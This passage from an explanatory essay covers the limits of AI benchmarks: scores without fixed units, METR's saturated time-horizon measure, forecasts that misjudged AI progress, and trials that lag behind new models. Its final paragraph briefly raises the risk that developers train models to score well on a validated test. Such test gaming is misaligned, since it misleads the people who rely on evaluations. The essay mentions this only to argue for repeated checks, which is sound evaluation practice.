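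The models kept their ranking, but their forecasts often misjudged the size of effects. On average, every model correctly predicted whether an effect would be positive or negative. Yet they expected the voice bot to increase repeat calls by about 0.5 percentage points, when the simulated increase was 0.1. A manager who picked the top-ranked model would therefore still get poor advice on whether some changes were worth their cost. Models that forecast well also didn't always plan well. GPT-6 Luna forecast almost as accurately as Claude Haiku 5.5, but its plans for the banks added little value, while Haiku's were among the better ones. Nobody has yet tried the models' plans in a working call centre.

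### Why ten points has no fixed size

The results of a trial can be in hours or cancers found. A benchmark score is usually the percentage of items a model got right, and the benchmark's makers choose the items, so a gain of ten points can represent a large or small improvement.

Suppose maths problems come in five levels of difficulty, and each year the best model learns to solve one more level. Two benchmarks, A and B, each have 100 problems. A has 60 problems at level 2, B has 60 at level 4, and both have 10 at each of the other four levels.

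| Year | Hardest level solved | Score on test A | Score on test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 70% | 20% |
| 3 | 3 | 80% | 30% |
| 4 | 4 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 100% |

Someone who followed test A would report a breakthrough in year 2 and a slowdown afterwards, while someone who followed test B would report slow progress until a breakthrough in year 4. Both charts rank the same models in the same order. The table is also based on the assumption that each level is an equal step, which needs justification.

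For the same reason, a score of 50% on FrontierMath did not mean that AI was halfway to doing a mathematician's job. A score may jump suddenly only because many of the items need the same skill. Converting scores to log-odds stretches the top and bottom of the scale, but the result still depends on the choice of items. Averaging many benchmarks can smooth out their individual oddities, but it doesn't provide a unit for measuring progress.

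### METR's time horizon

METR has tried using human working time as a unit for measuring tasks. Its researchers find out how long people with the right expertise need for each task in a set, mostly software tasks, and then run a model on the same tasks. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If it completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, its horizon is two hours.

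Siddiqui and Perera cite METR's finding that the time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, more than tripling each year. A manager can learn more from this than from a rise from 60% to 70% on a test, because she knows what a two-hour task is.

A 50% chance of success is too low for most work, though, and the model in the example reaches 80% only on half-hour tasks. A task's measured length also depends on whom METR times. The programmers in METR's first trial knew their projects so well that a newcomer might have needed several times as long for the same job, so one task could count as one hour or as five.

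The method also needs tasks that are hard enough. In early 2026, METR (2026) reported that even an expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated. By August, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) was describing the measure as saturated. So there is no dependable current estimate of the leading models' time horizons. If a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, the data don't show the task length at which its success would fall to 50%, and any horizon in hours is a guess about untested tasks.

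OpenAI's delegation figures offer a rough substitute. Its agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, so by METR's definition their horizon on that work was probably close to this range in October 2026. Months earlier, METR had almost run out of tasks that were hard enough for models, which suggests that models have a shorter horizon on a company's everyday research than on tasks prepared for a test. The comparison is loose because OpenAI and METR may judge success and human time differently.

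METR's time horizon may also help to interpret other scores. Epoch AI found that the logarithm of the time horizon closely tracked the Epoch Capabilities Index until METR's measure saturated. If that relationship still held, each extra point on the index would correspond to about the same percentage increase in the length of tasks a model can do. Nobody can check this for the newest models until METR has longer tasks. Epoch AI would also like to link index points to an economic measure, such as developers' revenue.

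### What forecasters got wrong

Checking forecasts against events is another way to test benchmarks, because it shows whether people who followed the scores formed accurate expectations. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) did this for 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who expected what those leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

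Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In March 2025 he expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath raised scores and may explain part of the gap. However, the best score had already passed 40% by the end of 2025, so the forecast would have been too low even without them.

Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI compared a survey's median forecasts for 2025 with that year's results, and most were fairly close. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of computer security, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

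Forecasts of how much AI would help people in the trials missed in the other direction:

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score in 2025 (median in the survey) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld score in 2025 (median in the survey) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |
| Time AI would save METR's 16 programmers (machine-learning experts) | 38% | 19% more time |
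| Laboratory novices with AI who would complete the core tasks (specialists and superforecasters) | 27% | 5.2% |

In the laboratory, part of the error came from underestimating how hard the tasks were. The same forecasters expected 12% of the novices without AI to succeed, and only 6.6% did. But they also expected AI to more than double the success rate, which the trial did not show. Hong and colleagues cite research in which forecasters overestimated the effects of other treatments in social science, so the overestimate of AI's effect may have little to do with AI.

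These results explain why claims that benchmarks exaggerate AI progress and claims that they understate it can both seem right. In early 2025, a manager relying on coding scores would have expected AI to save experienced programmers time, but it slowed down those in METR's study. Somebody who dismissed the scores as hype would have been unprepared for what models could do 18 months later. Scores are a poor guide to whether a particular person will work faster with a model, and they don't measure models' strengths in the many occupations that benchmarks leave out.

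Forecasters underestimated revenue as well as test scores. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Revenue has a natural unit, and customers rarely keep paying for something they find useless. But they can misjudge how much a product helps them. METR's programmers wrongly believed that AI had made them faster, and might have been willing to pay for it.

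### Why trials lag behind models

An organisation can run a benchmark on the day a model comes out. Trials take far longer, so most of them describe older systems:

| Trial | AI in use | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | software used in 2021–2022 | January 2026 |
| Laboratory novices | models from the summer of 2025 | February 2026 |
| METR's first trial | models from February–June 2025 | July 2025 |

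Some of the delay is unavoidable. Gommers and colleagues had to count cancers that appeared up to two years after screening. They tested version 1.7.0 of the Transpara software (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). In the laboratory trial, participants had to learn for weeks before anyone could judge their work. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the trial ended, too late to make much difference to most of them.

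Old results can still be useful. The finding that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up depends on people as well as models, so it may still hold for models newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the 19% slowdown is out of date, as METR acknowledges. A doctor or manager who reads about a trial should therefore ask whether its result depends on a weakness that newer models may no longer have, such as a tendency to give wrong DNA sequences.

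Trials also get harder to run as AI gets more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it. METR is considering several remedies, each with a drawback. Shorter trials with higher pay would keep more people in, but they cost more per hour and can't show what happens over months. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would stop them from withholding particular tasks, but the most enthusiastic AI users would be even less likely to join. METR could also set the tasks itself, but then, like a benchmark's makers, it would have to choose tasks that represent real work.

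Records of ordinary work are quicker to collect than field trial results. METR notes that the coding agent Claude Code writes about 4% of the changes that programmers save on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. That figure measures how widely programmers use the tool, but not how long the same work would have taken without it.

RehearsalBench suggests a cheaper approach. Researchers could check a quick test against real outcomes once and then use it to rank each new model on release. They would have to repeat the check from time to time, in case developers began to train their models to do well on the test.
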